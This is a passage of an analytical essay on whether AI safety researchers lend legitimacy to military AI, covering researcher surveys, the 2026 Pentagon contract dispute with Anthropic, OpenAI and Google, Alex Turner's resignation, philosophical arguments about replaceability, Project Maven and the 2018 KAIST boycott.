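The evidence on what researchers think is older than either program. In the best-known survey, CSET's, most AI professionals were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon projects. For that survey, published as *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people at American AI companies between March and May 2020. Only 4 percent replied, so the 160 respondents could easily have differed from the rest in their views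 of the military.

The survey included an experiment in which respondents imagined their employer bidding for a Pentagon contract. Of the 21 people who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 were willing to work on it. Only 8 of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective were willing. The groups are tiny, but the difference is large and fits the finding in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers object far more to weapons than to logistics.

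In the same survey, a majority said they would be more willing to work on a Pentagon project if the money was only for basic research. That supports Widder and colleagues' view that the "basic research" label helps recruit people, although respondents may simply have thought that basic research does less harm. Two-thirds had not heard of the Pentagon's then-new ethical principles before the survey. More than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, but nearly everyone else said the principles made them more willing. This is some of the most direct evidence that ethical language can make military work more acceptable to recruits.

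But relatively few respondents chose negative reactions from peers as a reason to avoid Pentagon work. If they judged their own motives correctly, most would not have needed to see colleagues do this work first, and by 2020 such examples could have done little more to normalize it in industry. However, people often underestimate how much others influence them, and safety researchers may care more about their peers' disapproval than engineers at large companies do.

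A later survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, reached more people. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys. RAND's 2021 survey drew 1,178 responses from software engineers, including some at defense contractors. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Only about 1 percent of the people RAND contacted responded.

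Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They cannot show a trend because RAND asked whether people were comfortable with military uses, while the earlier survey asked whether they would work on them. No later survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers in particular these questions.

### Did experience change their minds?

Aiken and colleagues found that people whose employers had done Pentagon-funded work felt more positive about such work, especially if they had worked on it themselves. This could be because military work becomes ordinary to those who do it, or because people who already liked the Pentagon were more likely to take its projects.

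Suppose a survey finds that 70 of 100 people who have worked on Pentagon projects view such work favorably, compared with 30 of 100 people who haven't. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if 100 of the 200 had favorable views all along and 70 of them took Pentagon projects, along with 30 of the 100 skeptics. Or the work could have changed people's views, if only 30 in each group were favorable at first and 40 of the 70 skeptics who did the work came to like it. A survey taken once would give the same result in both cases.

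Even a real change of mind about military work might come from learning more about it, which is not the normalization that worries critics. Someone could join a Pentagon project expecting to build weapons, find that it was about predicting equipment failures, and reasonably come to view it more favorably. CSET took a similar view when it urged the Pentagon to explain itself better and dispel misconceptions. Asking people with Pentagon experience how the military has used their work could help distinguish learning from habit. If they viewed military work more favorably but knew no more about those uses than anyone else, habit would be a better explanation.

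AI Forge offers an unusually good chance to test whether military funding changes researchers' views of the military or attracts people who already hold those views. University teams will present ideas at a Pitch Day, and a council will pick the winners. Teams that narrowly win and teams that narrowly lose have all chosen to apply, so they should start with similar views of the military. If both groups were surveyed before the decision and again a few years later, a growing gap would suggest that the funding had changed people's attitudes. The comparison would miss any change caused by writing the application, since both groups would have written one.

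## Safety researchers and the Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers stop restricting how the military used their models. Safety researchers at the leading AI companies then faced a harder choice than universities, which could respond to DARPA's call for AI Forge without giving anything up. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, while OpenAI and Google signed.

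The contracts offer a test of two claims. Critics say safety staff shield a company from criticism by making a deal look more careful than it is. Defenders say their presence leads to limits the company would not otherwise have sought. Both could be true, and limits would shield the company best if they sounded strict but forbade little that the military wants to do.

### The demand and the companies' answers

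In an AI strategy memo issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such terms let a government use a model for any purpose it regards as legal, so a company that objected to a particular use would have no contract term to cite.

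Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows an appeals court's account, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept the new terms by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

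The government went well beyond canceling a contract. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Hegseth wrote on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

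OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The press first reported Google's agreement on April 27.

| Company | Limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract prohibited both | Refused to drop the prohibitions, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed |
| OpenAI | Says its contract rules out both | Signed on February 27 |
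| Google | Reportedly says only that its AI "should not" serve such purposes | Signed by April 27 |

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the government had labeled it a supply-chain risk under two laws, so it had to fight two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic in full on August 27. According to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

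Anthropic did worse in Washington, D.C., where it challenged the other designation. A panel of the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers who might secretly sabotage a product, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. On November 20 Morse judged that the full court would probably take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

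### The protections in OpenAI's contract

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was among those who publicly defended the company's agreement, though without arguing hard for it. In a personal post on LessWrong, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026), Barak would have preferred AI companies to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying, and wrote that if someone had to do such work, "I'd prefer it not to be my own company."

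Barak nevertheless thought the contract could be the start of something useful, because the publicity might lead the industry to track AI-enabled surveillance as seriously as it tracks the risk of biological weapons. He described several protections:

- The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans, including by analyzing personal data it had bought.
- OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for the time being, and would announce any change.
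- The models would not direct lethal autonomous weapons.
- OpenAI would run its own safeguards and send its own engineers to work alongside the military.

OpenAI added in its public statement that the models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. It considered its guarantees better than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract.

Barak's own explanation suggests that the weapons limit, which sounds the most important, restricts very little. Armies want autonomous drones mainly because the drones keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and a drone that depends on a model in a distant data center would lose that advantage. Barak therefore doubted that OpenAI's models could have powered a killer drone under this deal. The models could still help people choose targets, as AI was reportedly doing in Iran. Barak called this "a very heavy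 burden" and wanted extensive testing first, but did not claim that the contract prohibited this use.

Former officials doubted the limits on surveillance. Brad Carson, who as the Pentagon's personnel chief had asked psychologists in 2016 to reconsider their interrogation ban, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract excluded intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral. But another former Pentagon official, who had worked on military AI, was also worried and called the contract's references to "intentional" surveillance a "get out of jail free card". An agency could collect Americans' data while looking for something else and say it had not intended to.

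Barak expected technical safeguards to be quite effective. Mass surveillance takes a huge number of requests, so a safeguard can miss almost all of them and still reveal the program. If each improper request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, someone who made 5,000 would have a 99 percent chance of being caught at least once.

That reasoning works only if improper requests look at least slightly different from proper ones. One commenter replied that surveillance could be indistinguishable from ordinary data analysis, in which case more requests would not help detect it. The commenter also expected the system to keep no records of what users asked, and doubted that OpenAI could be even 50 percent confident of stopping the Pentagon if it acted in bad faith. Barak agreed that the problem differed from detecting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but thought the same process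 of testing and improvement could work.

The safeguards may also have become harder to change. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. If the ban covers changes to safeguards, OpenAI might need the Pentagon's permission to tighten them after discovering misuse.

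Another commenter compared the contract to a lease. A landlord and tenant may both understand that the landlord will fix the dishwasher, but the tenant needs enforceable terms in case the landlord doesn't. The commenter cited Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement, who had pointed out that a contractor usually can't end a contract just because the government has broken it. Barak thought the dispute was unlikely to reach a court, and that a lawsuit would at least expose any surveillance. The commenter also asked whether Barak had read the whole contract, but Barak replied without answering that question.

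Barak's defense did little to protect OpenAI from criticism by these LessWrong readers. They took it seriously enough to argue over the details, but their trust in the deal seems to have depended on the contract, not on who vouched for it. One was appalled that an alignment researcher would stay at a company that was helping to wage a war. But LessWrong's readers are unusually knowledgeable, and a journalist or legislator who had never heard of zero data retention might have been more easily reassured.

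### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 a lawsuit produced documents that revealed some details of the negotiations. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for "OpenAI Mission Models" built for national security with "minimal refusal rates". AI companies train their public models to refuse some requests for safety reasons. The ordinary version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to rank targets for a drone strike.

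OpenAI said that this document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. If so, this is one of the better examples of a company winning a concession from the Pentagon in 2026. But a government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final, signed version, then withdrew the statement. A separate page shows that OpenAI agreed on February 6 to an expanded contract with the same version number. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

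Even if OpenAI's account is correct, it does not show who inside the company objected. Safety researchers may have insisted on the change, but a lawyer or communications adviser could also have objected because of how the phrase would look in a newspaper.

OpenAI also tried to use its position on Anthropic's behalf. It said it had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth made his formal determination against Anthropic four days after OpenAI signed. The request may have had some effect in private, but it failed to achieve its main purpose.

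### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed account of safety researchers trying to influence one of these deals. Turner summarized it in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. It is one participant's account, and Turner resigned over the deal after failing to stop it.

In January, Turner began opposing Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies after federal officers killed two people. When the Pentagon started pressing companies to accept terms allowing any lawful use, he opposed those terms too. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but would struggle to replace Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. He thought Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, might listen if Dean threatened to leave.

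About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, to give Dean something specific to ask for. The proposal would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defense. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for the cloud division, which sells to the government. The body could only advise, and could delay a deal by at most ten days. But if Pichai overrode its advice, employees working on AI would learn of it in an annual report.

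This was a modest proposal. It would have left Google's management free to sign any contract, and would mainly have made it harder to do so quietly.

Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Some of their junior colleagues liked it, but the senior staff never gave Turner an answer. In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work. At 11:45 one night, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed a Pentagon contract.

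According to Turner, the contract said Google's AI "should not" be used for certain purposes, but this wording was not binding, so the contract's limits were weaker than OpenAI's. He left Google on June 9.

Turner describes a form of cover that outsiders would not have seen. He says senior managers told him throughout March not to worry, because Google's leaders also cared about these issues and would not sign an all-lawful-use deal. Employees who believed this had less reason to protest while protest might still have mattered. Some of the managers may have believed it themselves, so this may not have been a deliberate tactic.

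Turner does not reveal what Dean said at lunch, and he infers that Dean never threatened to leave mainly from how weak the contract was. Turner also did not take part in Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. Dean might have pushed hard and lost. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms, so Google could have kept them only by giving up the contract. The deal is therefore better evidence that staff could not persuade Google to give up the contract than that they bargained badly.

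Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, a decision Turner welcomed. Hassabis may have more influence when a contract names its purpose than when it allows any lawful use, because a reviewer cannot weigh the harms of an unspecified use.

### Replies from the people Turner criticizes

Neither Google nor the people Turner names appear to have published a direct reply to his account, but some of their positions are known from other sources.

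Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed Google's ban on weapons work, and later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks the statement contradicts the announcement. The most charitable interpretation is that Hassabis meant the company still weighed benefits against harms. But the new principles no longer name things Google would not do regardless of the benefits.

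Turner also criticizes researchers outside the company. In late February he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for about a decade, called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" from the stage. The association promised its members a poll on whether to issue a statement, and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in support, but it never held the poll. Turner says the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, told him there was too little time before the deadline and that Anthropic had since spoken for itself.

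Lack of time is a reasonable excuse for the first two days, but Google did not sign for another two months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, also declined through his office to make a statement and gave no reason. Five months earlier, both men had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which names autonomous weapons.

Nothing in Turner's account suggests that Russell or Bengio kept quiet to protect a Pentagon contract, though critics of engagement might see their silence as evidence that working with the military silences researchers. Turner suspects they were partly afraid of the Trump administration. If he is right, punishing Anthropic may have silenced people who had no military work to lose. Russell and Bengio might also have thought that a statement would achieve nothing, or preferred to work in private.

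### The 2018 pledge

Much of Turner's case against his former colleagues depends on a pledge that the Future of Life Institute organized in 2018. Its signers said they would "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They also called on governments to pass laws against such weapons, and presented the pledge as their own standard until those laws existed. Google DeepMind signed as an organization, and Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Dean signed as individuals.

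Turner argues that anyone who signed the pledge had three honest choices after Google's deal: explain how staying was consistent with it, say they no longer stood by it, or quit.

A signer could try the first of these. A contract can fail to prohibit autonomous weapons without being a contract to build them, and Gemini might never have anything to do with one. Barak's point about jamming makes this more plausible, because a large model in a data center is poorly suited to steering a drone. On this view, a signer at Google supports autonomous weapons no more than someone who makes the office software a weapons designer uses.

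Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Google agreed not to restrict the Pentagon's uses, knowing that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons, so its staff cannot use ignorance of what happens next as an excuse. A model can also support such a weapon without flying it, for instance by writing the weapon's software or helping to analyze its tests.

I think the pledge's wording allows both readings, because "support" could mean anything from designing a weapon to working for a company that sells to the designer. But this ambiguity makes Turner's request for an explanation more reasonable. The signers used the pledge to tell the public what they would not do, and the public cannot tell which reading they meant.

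Turner also argues that when signers stay without explanation, governments and companies learn that safety researchers will not act even when someone crosses their clearest line, and so take the next commitment less seriously. If safety staff would stay whatever contract their company signed, an outsider can learn no more from their staying than from the approval of an expert who would approve anything.

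Few people left over the deal. Turner knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android platform, who said management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner thinks Dean honored the pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon deal.

### Hassabis's seat at the table

According to Hassabis, the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 barred military use of DeepMind's technology. He later tried and failed to get DeepMind a partly independent board. He told his biographer that he had first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone, but then decided to focus on "creating real trust". He wanted a seat "at the table" to help decide safety questions when they came up.

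It is reasonable to rely on a trusted executive more than on a contract or an ethics board. No contract anticipates every problem, and Hassabis doubted that an ethics board would do the right thing under pressure. An executive whom Google needs and trusts might stop a bad project before there is a public dispute. If a board can only object, the company may learn to avoid it.

Turner answers that the approach has now had a fair test. The Pentagon contract was about as clear an ethical question as Google DeepMind was likely to face, and the company got no binding limits. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but Google's terms were close to the worst Turner could imagine, so there was little room for a worse deal.

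That argument is strong about this contract but weaker about trying to influence a company from inside, because the Pentagon had decided in January to offer every supplier the same terms. Influence inside Google could not have produced binding limits unless Google was willing to lose the business or the Pentagon was bluffing. Anthropic's leaders also had inside influence, with more control over their company, and they were willing to lose the business. The Pentagon did not accept their limits either, so they achieved only their own refusal to take part.

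### How officials reacted to dissent

If safety researchers lend credibility to a deal by staying quiet, speaking out should take some of it away. The best evidence for this is a legal brief that AI researchers at rival companies filed in support of Anthropic on March 9, after it went to court. They called Anthropic's technical and policy concerns legitimate. Dean was the most prominent signer, and 18 of the signers were from Google DeepMind. Turner had recruited Dean and several of the others.

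On March 18 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They worried that it might agree to broad military use and then back out, as it had backed out of Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested. A former official said the signatures on the brief had added to their concern.

According to anonymous sources, a few dozen signatures made officials doubt whether Google would keep supplying military AI, though not whether military AI was ethical. This suggests that even a small amount of visible dissent can reach decision-makers. Private objections inside Google could not have had this effect, because officials would never have heard of them. Nothing in the report suggests that legislators or the public came to trust the program less.

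The officials' worry also did not stop the deal, which Google signed within six weeks. It might even have weakened Google's position, since a supplier may have to concede more to a customer that doubts its commitment. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would help explain why Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's.

The government seems to have responded to the risk of dissent by trying to take away suppliers' ability to act on it. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government's lawyers defended Anthropic's designation in May by arguing that the company might cut off its technology because of its "ideological" views. The presidential memo on modifying models followed in June. If the Pentagon had mainly wanted respectable partners, it would have tried to win the dissenters over, or at least to avoid a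 public fight with the AI company best known for safety.

### The Pentagon's need for ethical cover

Hegseth's January memo is the best evidence that the Pentagon no longer wants much ethical cover. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". Safety researchers would read it in their technical sense, but the passage is about how quickly the department adopts technology, so he could have meant agreement among its offices.

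In the memo, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in a statute. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for outside experts to test them. He also redefined "Responsible AI", the phrase the Pentagon had used for its ethical principles since 2020, under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

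Even recruitment now has a different rationale, though it was where a safety researcher's example had seemed most likely to matter. Hegseth expected the department's faster pace to attract the best American talent, and did not mention ethics.

The Pentagon still has some interest in safety expertise. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, describes more than 400 pages of records from the four companies' July 2025 agreements. The contracts scheduled the companies to provide "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might create. The Pentagon seems to have wanted knowledge rather than approval, since the contracts were secret and could not have reassured anyone outside. The article also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of AI companies' safety vocabulary, who doubted that the companies were as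 good at such forecasting as the contracts implied.

The Pentagon also still cares somewhat about appearances. After The Intercept asked about "minimal refusal rates", a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. Officials had little reason to deny that the phrase was there if they were happy for the public to think they wanted an AI that rarely refuses orders. They may, however, have been protecting OpenAI's reputation more than their own.

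### Why companies may need it more

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to decide whether its employees would accept a deal that let the military use ChatGPT for all lawful purposes. That deal covered a general chatbot service and came a few weeks before the classified agreement. The Pentagon can order its personnel to use a model, but an AI company's researchers can leave for a competitor eager to hire them. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. A week after it signed the classified agreement, protesters displayed mock killer robots outside the Capitol.

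In 1985, critics of missile defense thought the government was using scientists' prestige to impress Congress. In 2026, safety researchers' prestige seems to matter mostly inside the companies. When a respected researcher stays, or explains in public why the contract is tolerable, it becomes easier for colleagues to stay. The Pentagon benefits even if it doesn't care what the researcher thinks, because it gets a model from a company whose employees might otherwise have revolted.

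Anthropic's refusal could also help legitimize military AI, though in a different way. It earned the company much praise from AI researchers, and some of that goodwill could extend to the military work Anthropic was willing to do. The company's two prohibitions did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to identify targets in Iran. Barak observed that Anthropic's earlier defense contract had attracted relatively little attention. After the August ruling, the company said it remained focused on "working productively with the government" on national security.

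Anthropic's refusal could still have been sincere, since the company lost business and faced a serious legal threat. Some people also kept questioning the rest of its work. A LessWrong commenter who criticized OpenAI's deal, for example, had also objected to Anthropic's willingness to allow surveillance of foreigners. But no one appears to have surveyed whether people who admired the company's two red lines became more comfortable with the uses it still allowed.

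If companies need their safety staff's approval, the staff should have some bargaining power. This is easier to see at OpenAI than at Google. OpenAI presented its contract as a set of protections, which it may have sought partly out of concern about its employees. Google accepted weaker terms despite a petition, a letter with more than 600 names and a chief scientist who had publicly supported Anthropic. Its managers may have expected almost everyone who signed the letter to stay, which turned out to be correct.

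## Whether abstention leaves the field to others

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI signed within a day. According to the replaceability argument, someone else likewise does the work when a safety researcher refuses, and the military ends up with just as many systems, but slightly worse ones. Philosophers debated this argument in the 1970s, using chemical weapons as their example.

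### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined a chemist named George who has just finished a doctorate and can't find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. George wants to refuse because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the post will go to a contemporary without George's scruples, who will probably push the research "with greater zeal".

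Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's welfare, so they have to tell George to accept. He would support his family and slow the research down. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be right. In his view, utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, and if he drops it whenever doing so would increase total welfare, he loses his integrity.

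Integrity gives George a reason to refuse regardless of how his choice affects other people. Williams did consider whether that choice could set a precedent, since people sometimes take what others have done as permission to do the same. He dismissed this effect because George is "not in a sufficiently public situation", and because other chemists have probably made up their minds already. This reasoning applies to George and most engineers, but not to a well-known safety researcher, whose decision to join a targeting program would reach colleagues, journalists and officials.

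### Glover's objections to the excuse

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He noted that a hired killer could use it too, since someone else will always take the contract. But as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, Glover believed that only consequences matter, so he could not reject the excuse just because a killer could use it. He asked instead whether the weapons scientist had counted all the consequences.

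People often overlook the other work a scientist could do after turning down a weapons job. The rival for that job probably doesn't choose projects for their social value. If the rival takes it, the scientist is free to look for something more useful.

Glover also described what this debate calls legitimization. By accepting the job, the scientist may raise the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect his views. One objection is that anyone who takes the job will have this effect, but Glover replied that a principled refusal can also do good. If the scientist accepts, the rejected candidates will complain about the job market rather than try to discredit the research. If he refuses on moral grounds, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite.

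Taking the job can change the scientist as well. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubted that people can confine this kind of dishonesty to one part of their lives.

A researcher who joins a program to restrain it may also come to believe in it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, mentions a pointed skeptic of Maven who in 2022 took charge of the agency that had absorbed much of it and was "fully sold" within a few years. The skeptic may have had good reasons, since the software improved a lot in that time. But the replaceability argument depends on a scrupulous insider staying more scrupulous than the replacement would have been.

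Glover thought these considerations could be outweighed. A scientist with a large family, no other offers and little influence might be right to take the weapons job. He contrasted such a person with Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, whose refusal to go along with others could matter enormously, so the excuse is weakest for famous people.

Many researchers would say that their own influence is too small to count. In an example from Glover that applies to them, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover inferred that an unnoticeable contribution to a harm counts as a fraction of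 it, not as zero.

He made an exception for outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where a vote matters only if it changes the winner. The debate about military AI involves both kinds of outcome. Attitudes within a profession change gradually, so each researcher who makes military work look ordinary is responsible for a small share of the change. A Senate vote has a threshold, so a famous name that raises the majority from 70 to 71 doesn't change the result.

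Glover was unpersuaded by Williams's appeal to integrity. He argued that when someone refuses to take part in wrongdoing whatever the consequences, other people usually suffer those consequences. He also thought we could admire the character of people who refuse without concluding that they chose correctly.

### A break-even calculation

If only consequences matter, the dispute is partly about quantities. Suppose a program fields 100 systems, and a better adviser would reduce each system's chance of a serious failure to 8 percent, from 9 percent under the adviser the program would otherwise hire. If the better adviser joins, expected serious failures fall from 9 to 8.

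But the better adviser's name may also help the program grow. With 112.5 systems and an 8 percent failure rate, expected failures are back to 9. So the adviser does more harm than good if their name expands the program by more than 12.5 percent.

If instead nobody would replace the better adviser, and the failure rate without one were 10 percent, the program would have to grow by 25 percent, to 125 systems, before joining did more harm than good. Having a replacement available halves the growth needed to cancel the benefit. In this example, replaceability therefore weakens the case for joining, although defenders usually cite it as a reason to join.

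It also matters what the replacement can replace. The table assumes that a respected name expands the program by 20 percent.

| The replacement | Expected failures if the researcher refuses | Expected failures if the researcher joins |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled and unknown | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Less skilled but equally respected | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Equally skilled but unknown | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Equally skilled and equally respected | 9.6 | 9.6 |

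Anyone who defends joining a military AI program by saying "someone else will do it" has to say whether that person would have the same skill, the same reputation, or both. If the replacement would be equally skilled, joining adds no benefit. Joining also does no additional harm by legitimizing the program if the replacement would be equally respected, because the program would have grown anyway. The case for joining is therefore strongest when the replacement would be just as respected but less competent.

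One person would probably cause far less than 20 percent growth. The thousands of scientists who refused missile-defense money in the 1980s reduced the program's 1987 budget by at most about 14 percent. But one adviser may also improve safety by less than a percentage point. If the adviser cut the failure rate only from 9 to 8.9 percent, growth of just over 1 percent would cancel the benefit.

The calculation also counts only failures. Critics would add the people killed by systems that work as intended, and defenders would add the attacks those systems prevent. Either number could easily be larger than the number of failures.

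### Project Maven without Google

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is probably the most familiar example of replaceability in military AI. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019.

The usual account is that Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Project Maven from Google. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions this account because contract records show that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on the project. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft began in 2019 and received $30 million, while Amazon began in 2020 and received $20 million. Their contracts focused on identifying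 objects in aerial footage, similar to Google's earlier work.

Palantir's main contribution was the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which officers now use to choose targets and assign weapons to them. By Kraus's account, the Maven team started working on it with Palantir in 2018 as a way to display the footage together with the AI's detections.

Even Google's own software stayed in use for a while. Another company maintained the algorithms for the Maven team until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

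The program has since grown considerably. A five-year contract in 2024 was meant to bring the system to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A Pentagon official said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for the system and a related platform in fiscal year 2027.

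Google's refusal did not stop Maven, though it may have slowed it down. Kraus calls the withdrawal a "major setback". After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have been alive if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance. This is hard to believe without more evidence, because Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time and he had a stake in the project. But if he was right, the refusal did make a difference, so defenders of engagement can't blame Google's exit for these deaths and also argue that it changed nothing.

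Manson's book describes someone like Williams's keener rival. Asked why they wanted to work on Maven, a job applicant answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population". The early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant the job. This is only one anecdote, but it makes the worry about who applies when scrupulous people stay away more plausible.

The protest may have had other unwelcome effects. Palantir's business with the Pentagon seemed to be winding down until Maven revived it, so Google's exit might have strengthened a more willing supplier. However, Palantir was building a platform that the Maven team wanted anyway. Since soon after the controversy, journalists have also been unable to get records about Maven through freedom-of-information requests. The timing suggests a connection to the protest but doesn't establish one.

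There seem to be plenty of companies willing to replace Google. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that the industry viewed the Pentagon as an attractive customer and that contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. People who dislike the Pentagon may have been less likely to answer, but the events of 2026 support the same conclusion.

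All of this evidence concerns software suppliers. Google provided engineering work that other engineers could also do. Maven is much weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon can replace a respected critic's approval.

### The KAIST boycott

A 2018 boycott of KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, targeted its reputation. KAIST launched a defense AI center that February with the weapons maker Hanwha Systems. The Future of Life Institute (2018) noted that Hanwha made cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries have banned.

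In early April, 56 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST that Toby Walsh had organized. Fortune (2018) named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signers. According to Crowder (2018), the signers would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president gave assurances that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for these assurances without receiving them.

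KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing "killer robots" and would not research autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The researchers ended the boycott on April 9, less than a week after it began.

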